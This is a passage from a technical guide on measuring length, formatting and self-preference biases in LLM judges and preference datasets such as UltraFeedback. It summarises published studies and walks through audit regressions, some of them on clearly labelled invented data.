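A single correlation also averages over different tasks. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, the rank correlation between a response's length and its flattery score was 0.18 overall. It rose to 0.55 for prompts that applied pressure from authority and fell to −0.16 for prompts that sought praise, where the most flattering responses were short and gushing. *The Granularity Gap* argues that a judge biased by length alone would show a positive correlation in every category. The negative correlation therefore rules out length as the whole explanation, but the judge could still have a constant length bias that other factors outweigh on the praise-seeking prompts.

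Comparing answers from the same model to the same prompt helps isolate the effect of length, but the answers can still differ in quality. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had one small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts. They then asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They did not count this as proof of bias, because the longer answers may have been better. To show bias, a researcher needs either pairs that differ in length but not in quality, or a second opinion on the quality.

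### Padding an answer

Padding experiments try to create such pairs. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers from MT-bench that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that the padded answer made each point in the list twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both failed in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. All three judges rated two identical answers as a tie, so they did not always pick a winner.

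These percentages represent 2 failures for GPT-4 and 21 for each of the other two judges. With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%, and the other two judges' from about 72% to 99%. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 is much less susceptible to this trick than the others, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 fails.

The kind of padding matters more than the sample size. Making every point twice makes an answer worse, so the test measures the judge's reward for length minus its penalty for repetition. A judge with a sizeable length bias could pass if its penalty for repetition were larger, so passing is only weak evidence against bias, though failing is strong evidence of it. The long responses in UltraFeedback are mostly long for other reasons, such as background, caveats and extra examples, and the test doesn't measure how the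 judge scores those. Results also vary by judge. *Judging the Judges* found that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version of padded pairs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, used a more realistic kind of lengthening, though they tested lawyers and not a model. The lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. In 99.3% of pairs, the better document was longer. To separate quality from length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker document to reverse the difference in length. If the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the rewrite would have about 1,300. Twelve lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

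Suppose that merit and length each move the preference away from 50%, and that the rewrite reverses only the length effect. Then merit plus length equals 20.3 points and merit minus length equals −6.3, so merit contributes 7.0 points and length 13.3, or about 66% of the original advantage. This assumes that the longer version of the weak document was no better than the short one. It may well have been better, since extra length can bring nuance and attention to detail, and in that case some of the 13.3 points are due to merit.

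### Comparing the judge with people

Padding experiments require a judge that is still in service. A comparison with existing human labels does not, provided that the judge and the people labelled the same pairs. Saito and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs and calculated:

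*verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | people preferred the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people preferred the longer)*

A value of zero means the judge disagrees with people equally often in both groups. A positive value means its disagreements favour long responses. Saito and colleagues got 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. The two imaginary judges from earlier both agreed with people on 85% of 1,000 pairs. The one that spread its mistakes evenly would score 0, and the one whose mistakes all favoured the longer response would score 0.30.

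Saito and colleagues point out that the measure records which response was longer but not by how much, so opposite errors at small and large length differences can cancel out. They recommend also plotting agreement against the length difference.

The second is that noise in the human labels can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and people choose wrongly in a random 30% of pairs. A perfect judge would then disagree with people on 39% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response and on 22% of the pairs where they chose the longer one. It would score 0.17 despite having no length bias. The problem mostly disappears if long and short responses are about equally good. If the longer one is better in 52% of pairs, the perfect judge scores only 0.03. HH-RLHF looks closer to this case, since *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026)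 found that the responses people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940. Noise therefore probably explains only a small part of GPT-4's score of 0.328.

Another option is to test the judge on pairs that people called ties, as *AudioJudge* did. When an unbiased judge picks a winner in these pairs, it should pick the longer response half the time.

Other comparisons did not find that AI judges favour length more than people do. *PARIKSHA* (2024) collected human and GPT verdicts on the same answers in ten Indian languages. Both slightly favoured the longer answer, and people did so a little more than the model. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses in either human or AI rankings. Maia Polo and colleagues found that some newer judges scored long responses lower than people did. GPT-4's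 figure on HH-RLHF is therefore evidence about one judge on one kind of data, and an analyst can't assume it applies to UltraFeedback.

Numerical scores can be tested more directly by subtracting the human score from the judge's and checking whether the difference changes with length. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) did this for answers to questions about software code. Its panel of models scored answers lower than people did, by 4.85 points for answers under 100 words and 1.16 points for answers of 100 to 300 words. The correlation between length and the judge-minus-human difference was 0.18, so length explained about 3% of the variation. Human and model scores still correlated at 0.92 or higher within every length group.

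### Comparing answers of the same length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) investigated why LLM judges prefer longer answers. They assume that the quality a judge perceives has two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate by its conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

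They tested each part with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers under different prompts and judged them. Prompts asking for illogical, biased or toxic answers cut the win rate far below 50%, although information mass stayed about the same. Pasting the same answer three times also lowered the win rate. When the prompt changed only the amount of detail, detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons with ordinary answers, and concise answers won 16.0%.

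This judge did not reward length alone, since the triple copies did not win. It is less clear whether it rewarded useful information, because entropy rises almost automatically with length, and an irrelevant paragraph on a new subject adds to it just as a relevant one does.

Hu and colleagues also had 25 people from the technology industry compare the same answers. Their results are more informative than the entropy. People gave the detailed answers a win rate of 61.6% and the concise ones 10.8%, a gap of 50.8 points. The gap with GPT-4 was 49.9 points. For answers by Llama 3 70B, the gap was 40.5 points with people and 39.7 with GPT-4, and for Qwen1.5 72B it was 36.3 with people and 29.5 with GPT-4. By this test, GPT-4 was no more sensitive to length than people were. Saito and colleagues found the opposite, but they used an older GPT-4, weaker responses and different human judges.

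Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to remove length from the comparison. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers, the shortest with up to 200 words and the longest with 800 to 1,000. The judge then compared each new answer with the reference in the same length band. The win rate of the detailed answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, and the win rate of the concise answers rose from 16.0% to 28.4%. GPT-4's win rates had been three to five percentage points away from the human ones, and they moved to within about one point.

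Besides removing credit for useful detail, matching can make the comparison too easy. A reference that GPT-4 had to stretch to 900 words may contain padding, which makes it easier to beat. When Hu and colleagues compared the five sets with the ordinary references, which average 364 words, the win rate rose from 20.7% in the shortest band to 71.2% in the fourth, then fell to 67.0% in the longest. Extra length can evidently stop raising the win rate, and a straight line fitted to scores and word counts would miss this.

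An analyst with a released dataset can't add new reference answers but can still match responses by length, keeping only pairs from the same prompt whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%.

### Length gaps in released datasets

Hu and colleagues believe the bias starts with human raters, who prefer detailed responses, and that reward models learn this preference and pass it on to the models trained with them. As evidence, they found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 popular preference datasets. But models labelled several of these datasets, including two versions of UltraFeedback, so only some of the 14 can be evidence of what people prefer.

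People's own ratings provide better evidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried more weight in people's ratings of AI responses than any quality its survey had asked them about. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at some point, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter responses more often gave length less weight in their ratings, so participants' preference for length seems to be at least partly a real taste.

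*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives average lengths for several datasets, including the pair version of UltraFeedback. The table adds figures for HH-RLHF and for the preference data behind Tülu 3, which come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

| Dataset | Labels from | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | People | 191.6 words | 159.8 words | 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
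| HH-RLHF | People | 956 characters | 940 characters | 2% | *Preference learning in shades of gray* |
| AlpacaEval comparisons | GPT-4 | 325.4 words | 239.4 words | 36% | Zhang and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback pairs | GPT-4 | 198.3 words | 175.5 words | 13% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 preferences | GPT-4o | 443.9 tokens | 441.3 tokens | 1% | *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* |

UltraFeedback's gap is smaller than the one in the Chatbot Arena votes, which came from people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-4 about four specific aspects reduced the influence of superficial features. That is plausible, but the gaps also depend on which responses were compared. In AlpacaEval, 258 models of very different strength were compared with the same baseline, and if the stronger models also wrote longer responses, the gap would be large with any judge.

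The average also does not show how often the shorter response wins. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) extracted two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from the 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one where the chosen response was longer and one where it was shorter. The shorter response therefore won in at least 44% of all the pairs, and the longer one in at most 56%.

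The 13% gap shows that training on these pairs exposes a model to longer text on the chosen side, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 overrated that text. The pairs contain no human verdicts, and each chosen response was paired with a random response from another model, which may have been both shorter and worse.

### Auditing a dataset

An audit can get further with the original scores, in four steps.

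1. Pair up the responses to each instruction. For every pair, calculate the difference in score, *d*, and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their lengths, *ℓ*. An *ℓ* of 1 means that the first response is twice as long as the second. Working within instructions cancels the difficulty of the question and any leniency that the four responses shared.
2. Regress *d* on *ℓ* with no intercept, since swapping the two responses reverses both signs. The slope is *Σℓd / Σℓ²*, in points per doubling of length. Cluster the standard errors by instruction, and plot *d* against *ℓ* to look for bends. Then add an indicator for each model, to see how much of the slope comes from strong models that write more.
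3. Repeat this for each type of task. In UltraFeedback, the collection that an instruction came from is a rough guide to its type.
4. On pairs that people have also scored, run the regression once with the judge's score differences and once with the human ones. The judge's slope minus the human slope estimates the length bias.

In an invented dataset, one response has 400 words and a rating of 4.5, and another to the same instruction has 200 words and a rating of 4.0, so *d* is 0.5 and *ℓ* is 1. Over the whole dataset, the slope is 0.30 points per doubling. The analyst then has people rate 400 pairs from each of three task types on the judge's scale.

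| Task | Judge's slope | Human slope | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Explanations | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.30) |
| Short factual answers | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.21) |

In creative writing, the judge and people both reward length heavily. The audit finds no bias there, although the interval is too wide to exclude a modest one. For explanations, a little under half of the judge's slope matches what people reward, and the rest is bias. Short factual answers have the smallest slope but the largest bias, because the judge marks extra length up while people mark it down. An analyst who stopped at the third step would therefore have misidentified the task with the most bias. A negative difference would mean that the judge underrates long responses.

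The bottom row gives the length coefficient for the error model. If a new prompt makes answers 1.5 times as long, which is 0.58 of a doubling, the judge's bias adds about 0.08 points to the prompt's apparent benefit. Treating the full slope of 0.30 as bias would put the figure at 0.18 and wrongly count real improvements in the longer answers as bias.

The intervals assume that the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points and that *ℓ* has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 pairs per task instead of 400, the intervals would be twice as wide, and the result for explanations would no longer be distinguishable from zero. Random noise in human ratings widens the intervals but does not bias the slope. If humans vote for the better response instead of rating each one, noise pulls the share of human votes for the longer response towards 50% and makes the judge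 look more biased than it is.

A reward model is cheaper than human raters but a poor substitute for them. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independently trained reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's preferences. However, when Hu and colleagues tested ten common reward models on GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers, all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. If the reference shares the judge's bias, the subtraction in the fourth step hides it. Using correct answers to factual questions as the reference avoids this problem, but doesn't measure clarity or usefulness.

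Without reference labels, the audit ends at the third step. The judge's slope is a fair upper limit on the bias for tasks where extra length does no harm, but not for the short factual answers in the example, where the slope was 0.14 and the bias was 0.22.

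## Measuring whether the labels reward style and formatting

Because formatting and length go together, a judge that rewards one can appear to reward the other. The cleanest way to separate the two is an experiment with pairs of answers that have the same content and differ only in presentation. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, or pick the two versions about equally often. A simple summary is the signed bias score:

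*style score = P(judge prefers the formatted version) − P(judge prefers the plain version)*

The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the formatted version minus the share in which it picks the plain one, so it runs from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the formatted version in 70% of pairs, the plain one in 20% and neither in 10% scores +0.50. Some papers report a win rate that counts a tie as half a win. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1 gives the same score.

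### Keeping the content fixed

A program can remove bold type by deleting asterisks, but turning a list into paragraphs takes rewriting, which researchers usually have a language model do. The model may also fix a typo, drop an example or change the tone, and those changes will also affect the judge's labels.

Accidental changes to an answer's content are easy to miss when adding formatting. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about what the last word spoken at the end of the world would be. It reversed its preference once the losing answer had bold type and numbering. The formatted copy also lacks a sentence from the original, about a scientist who realises a mistake too late. Losing that sentence probably didn't help the copy, so the example still supports their point, but an added sentence could have produced the same reversal.

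In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) rewrite every response twice to correct for unintended changes that the rewriting introduces. They designed the method for reward models, but it suits any judge that gives scores. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for markdown and 0.2 for clean spelling, and the rewriting model always corrects spelling. A misspelled markdown answer rewritten as prose loses 0.3 points and gains 0.2, so markdown seems to be worth only 0.1. A misspelled prose answer rewritten as markdown gains 0.5. The second rewrite turns the first back into the original format, and the two rewrites are then compared. Both have clean spelling, so their scores differ by 0.3 whichever format the original had.

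This works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if the judge's reward for them adds to its reward for the format. A model that drops words like "because" when it writes bullet points, but not when it writes paragraphs, violates the first condition. Reber and colleagues also compared the scores of the original responses with those of the double rewrites. The scores should match if the rewrites changed only the target feature, but they differed.

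Other studies restrict which pairs of answers they compare. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length when sampling pairs to test other biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs professionally formatted wrong answers to maths problems with correct answers in plain text. The content doesn't need to be identical because the right verdict is known. However, a judge may choose the wrong answer because it can't do the maths, so the test needs the same pairs without the formatting as a baseline.

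### Five judges on the same pairs

For *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions twice, with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. The questions covered maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, with ten on each. Five judges then compared the versions in both orders, so a preference for the first answer would cancel out. The table also gives the judges' length scores, which come from a separate set of pairs and are positive when a judge prefers the longer answer.

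| Judge | Style score | Factual questions only | Creative writing only | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

GPT-4o favoured markdown for factual questions and prose for creative writing, which many readers would consider good taste. These opposite preferences average to an almost neutral +0.10. An analyst who applied that average to a dataset of stories would get the direction of the bias wrong. The topic scores are rough, though, because each comes from only ten questions.

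Markdown may also make an answer easier to read, in which case a judge is right to prefer it. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 of the answers, with the markdown rendered. They picked the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

Those percentages understate Llama's preference. Llama picked prose in only 3% of pairs and otherwise picked the formatted answer or declared a tie, while the two people never declared a tie. Llama's signed score on these pairs is +0.70, compared with +0.13 for both GPT-4o and the people. The human percentage is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. One of the two annotators designed the study, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. But even if the true human rate were 70%, both Gemini models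 and Claude would be well above it.

The length scores come from 50 pairs, each made up of a short answer and an expansion meant to add no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. In 16 pairs the expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. With 50 pairs, a score near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.28. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a clear bias towards longer answers. Claude's score of −0.12 is too close to zero to establish a bias towards shorter ones, although it clearly differs from Llama's.

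The prompt also affects these biases. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26, while Claude's style score fell from 0.68 to 0.49. A bias measured on one judge therefore may not hold for another judge, or even for the same judge with a different prompt. None of these five models labelled UltraFeedback, so their scores show what to test for in that dataset but can't be used to correct it.

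### Lists, bold text and emojis

Markdown combines several features, and a judge may favour some more than others. Zhang and colleagues tested six patterns separately, using responses from seven small open models. For each pattern, they picked 200 responses that contained it and made a copy of each with the pattern removed. GPT-4 Turbo and several reward models then compared the two versions. The table gives the win rate of the version with the pattern when the judge was GPT-4 Turbo or one of two reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX. The last two columns show how common each pattern is in preferred and rejected responses, first in human votes from Chatbot Arena and then in the pair version of UltraFeedback.

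| Pattern | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM | FsfairX | Human votes: preferred / rejected | UltraFeedback: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 7.6% / 4.5% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| List | 75.8% | 50.5% | 68.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0.7% / 0.6% | 1.1% / 1.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% | 18.5% / 15.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
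| Link | 87.3% | 27.0% | 64.5% | 1.2% / 1.1% | 3.2% / 2.3% |
| Opening such as "Sure" | 88.8% | 28.5% | 59.5% | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.9% / 11.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every pattern. It preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs, called 19% ties and preferred the plain version in 1%. Lists had the weakest effect, which may be weaker than the table shows, because the paper's breakdown into wins and ties implies a lower figure, 71%. The result for links is not purely about style, because removing a link also removes content that can be useful.

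The reward models mostly favoured bold text but differed on the other style features. FsfairX preferred the version without emojis in 85% of pairs. The reward models' win rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's, because these two models never produced a tie. A score increase of even a thousandth of a point counts as a full win, so ArmoRM's 98% win rate for bold text shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one.

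Zhang and colleagues did not give these pairs to people. They compared how common each pattern is in preferred and rejected responses, and conclude that GPT-4 usually has stronger format preferences than people do. Their best evidence is from AlpacaEval, where 42.8% of the responses GPT-4 preferred had bold text, compared with 16.8% of those it rejected. As with AlpacaEval's length gap, though, how the stronger models tend to write may explain part of the difference.

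UltraFeedback doesn't show the same pattern. Its gap for lists, 6.6 percentage points, is slightly smaller than the 7.2-point gap in human votes. Exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure" are a little rarer in its preferred responses, although GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured both in the experiment. The judge version and prompt differ, and real differences in quality between the responses may hide a bias. Whatever the reason, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates are poor predictors of UltraFeedback's labels.

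### Style against factual accuracy

A style preference matters more if it is strong enough to make a wrong answer win. Wu and Aji (2023) tested for this in *Style Over Substance* with gpt-4-0613, one of the two GPT-4 versions that probably labelled UltraFeedback. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answers to 40 general questions. Some had factual errors, some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. They checked every answer by hand and edited those that didn't fit the description. Crowd workers, 20 experts with postgraduate degrees and two models then judged pairs of answers.

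They report Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two ratings implies a probability of winning. The table converts some of their ratings into probabilities. The last column is from a second experiment, in which GPT-4 judged accuracy alone.

| Answer that should win on accuracy | Opponent | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 91% |
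| Correct but short | Several minor factual errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 72% |
| Correct with bad grammar | Several major factual errors | 49% | 78% | 37% | 78% |

GPT-4 was better than the crowd workers, and apparently better than the experts, at rejecting answers with major errors when the two answers were equally long and well written. But it rated a fluent answer with major errors above a correct one with bad grammar, while the experts strongly preferred the correct one. The expert figures are approximate because they come from only 200 comparisons across all 12 kinds of answers.

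When Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy, GPT-4 favoured the correct answer in all three comparisons. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors but gave them little weight in a general verdict, partly because the general prompt also asked about the level of detail. This is encouraging for UltraFeedback, which rates truthfulness separately. But separate questions don't completely remove the influence of style. If neither answer has a factual error, a well-written one would still beat one with bad grammar on accuracy about 74% of the time.

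Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They had four judges, including GPT-4o, rate models on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as overall. Across models, the style rating correlated at 0.999 on average with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't establish that style determined the overall score, because the same prompt asked for all the ratings, and a judge's overall assessment of an answer may affect how it rates something as vague as style.

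In a more informative experiment, they took responses from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, made the same type of change to every response, and had GPT-4o mini score them again. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the Llama model's score by 13%. Making the responses as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and giving them an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. They told the rewriting model to keep every factual claim when it changed the style, but extreme compression can still remove useful explanation.

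A user might also prefer an answer with one wrong detail to an insulting one, and the experiment had no human ratings for comparison. It therefore shows that this judge penalised tone far more than a factual error, but not how much of the penalty was bias. GPT-4o mini may also have missed some of the false facts, and the scores would look the same if it had noticed them but given them little weight.

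### How formatting affects human votes

Chatbot Arena has enough votes to estimate how much people themselves reward formatting. Its leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, describes how it added style to the model:

*P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)*

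Here *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)* turns any number into a probability. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one style feature (length or the number of headers, lists or bold elements), and *γ* is the weight voters give that feature. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, *(A − B)/(A + B)*, and then normalises the result. Lengths of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count as very different, and lengths of 500 and 520 as nearly the same.

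| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Adding length to the model cuts the weight on lists by 72%, while adding markdown cuts the weight on length by only 7%. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contain them. With both length and markdown in the model, a one-unit increase in length raises the chance of winning an even match to 56%, compared with 51% for a one-unit increase in lists.

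Small weights can still change a ranking when models' scores are close. With both controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These weights are associations, as LMSYS acknowledges, and may partly reflect real quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) illustrates the problem. Its model of votes on a newer leaderboard also includes loading time, and users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate the delay with careful thought, but also that the model may omit a factor associated with slow answers. Omitted factors could also contribute to the model's positive weights on length and markdown.

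### When a preference for style is an error

As with length, whether a reward for formatting counts as bias depends on the analyst's purpose. If the purpose is to predict which answer users will choose, the bias is only the difference between how much the judge rewards formatting and how much users do. By that standard, GPT-4o showed little or no bias on Soumik's 30 pairs, and a judge that ignored markdown completely might do slightly worse.

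If the labels are meant to identify the correct answer, rewarding style or formatting is an error even when people do it too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both human and model judges. Wu and Aji's crowd workers barely distinguished correct answers from those with major errors. Calibrating a judge to such votes would make its labels less accurate.

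Most analysts want to measure something in between, such as how useful an answer is, and the effect of style on usefulness depends on the setting. Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, but markdown symbols are a nuisance in a plain-text email and worse in a voice assistant. The user may also have asked for a particular style. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of Chatbot Arena's method to emojis and tone, found that neutral answers lost to positive ones, and that they also lost to very negative ones 54% of the time. It attributes the second result to users who ask a chatbot to insult them. In August 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, stopped applying style control by default to its leaderboard for models that search the web. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style has different effects there than in ordinary chat.

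A reasonable default is to count the style and formatting preferences of careful readers who see the text as users would as part of quality, and to treat any further preference in the labels as error.

### Auditing a dataset for style

The model that labelled UltraFeedback is no longer available, so an audit has to use the style differences already in the data. A short program can count the main style and formatting features.

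| Feature | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Code blocks | Sections between triple backticks | Missing a block that was cut off before its closing backticks |
| Headers | Lines that start with one to six # signs and a space | Counting comments in code |
| List items | Lines that start with a bullet, a hyphen or a number | Counting lines of dialogue that start with a dash |
| Bold spans | Text between pairs of double asterisks | Counting the power operator in Python code |
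| Hedges | Phrases such as "might", "I think" and "it is possible" | Counting "might" as a noun, or hedges inside a quotation |

Removing code blocks before counting anything else prevents two of these mistakes. Length should be the number of words left after removing markdown symbols, which would otherwise add to the count. Hedges need extra care because a judge may be right to reward one on a doubtful claim and penalise one on a well-known fact. Some models in UltraFeedback were also prompted to state their confidence, so the analyst should control for that prompt. For judges still in use, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) provides a benchmark for testing how such phrases affect single grades and pairwise verdicts.

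The regression is the same as in the length audit, including the indicators for each model, but it adds the differences in all the style features. LMSYS's ratio works for the features that are counts, and is set to zero when neither response in a pair has the feature.

Fitting the model with length alone, style alone and both, as LMSYS did, helps separate the effect of style from that of length. In an invented dataset, responses with a list are on average 0.8 of a doubling longer than those without. The judge adds 0.10 points for a list and 0.25 points per doubling of length. With style alone, the regression gives lists a coefficient of 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, three times the correct figure. With both, it gives the correct 0.10 and 0.25. If the same regression on human ratings of the same pairs gives 0.06 for lists and 0.15 for length, the judge's estimated biases are the differences, 0.04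 and 0.10. An analyst who treated the 0.30 from the style-only model as bias would overstate the bias towards lists more than sevenfold.

Correlated features also make the estimates less precise. If lists and length have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error on each coefficient is about 1.4 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Headers, lists and bold text are also correlated with one another, so none of them may be individually significant even when formatting clearly matters. A joint test of all the style coefficients is therefore better than separate tests for deciding whether formatting has any effect.

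UltraFeedback rates truthfulness and helpfulness separately, so you can estimate the effect of bold type on each. Bold type doesn't make a claim true, so two equally accurate responses should get the same truthfulness rating whether or not they use it. If bold type has a positive coefficient for truthfulness after controlling for length and model, that suggests bias more strongly than the same coefficient for helpfulness. It isn't proof, because a model may use more formatting on subjects where it is more accurate.

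Comparing the coefficients with human ratings requires enough pairs that differ in the feature. Bold text appears in only about 3% of UltraFeedback's paired responses, so a random sample of 400 pairs would include at most about 23 where only one response has it. The analyst should oversample pairs that differ in bold text, headers or code blocks, and weight them back to their true shares when estimating an average for the whole dataset.

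## Measuring whether the judge favours its own and related models' text

GPT-4 gave its own MT-bench answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues declined to call this self-preference because they had little data, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also overrated some of the other models.

GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models, so even a perfect judge would prefer its answers most of the time, and probably more often than people do. People agreed with each other on 81% of pairs in MT-bench, which is about what we would see if each person picked the wrong answer in a random 10% of pairs. If GPT-4's answer really is better in 90% of pairs, people who err at that rate would choose it in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it in 90%, a gap of eight points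 without any favouritism. At this error rate the gap can't exceed ten points, so errors in people's votes could explain the extra wins GPT-4 gives itself, but probably not those Claude-v1 gives itself.

Later studies differ mainly in how they establish which answer deserved to win.

### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, in both orders, and asked it in separate prompts which summary it preferred and which it had written. The table gives each model's average confidence in choosing its own summary, where 0.5 means no preference on the first question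 and no ability to tell on the second.

| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 clearly preferred its own summaries, but they may have been the best ones. Panickssery and colleagues had no quality ratings to settle this. They point out that two models' preferences for their own text add up to more than 1, so the two can't both be right. This is weaker evidence of self-preference than it seems, because one of the models may be guessing. If GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's, GPT-4 might correctly score its own at 0.9. Llama 2, which reversed 89% of its verdicts when the order changed, would score its own at 0.5, making the total 1.4 even though neither model favoured itself.

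A further experiment tested whether a model's ability to recognise its own text affects its preference for that text. It trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. Training on CNN articles raised GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN from 0.48 to 0.96 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.97. Across all the trained models, the preference score increased linearly with the recognition score.

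However, a model trained heavily on one question may simply give the same answer to the other, because both show two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2". One control experiment fits this explanation. When GPT-3.5 learned only to pick the longer CNN summary, its recognition score fell to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19, as if it were still answering the question about length.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. They define the bias as:

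*P(judge prefers its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge prefers its own answer's rival | people preferred the rival)*

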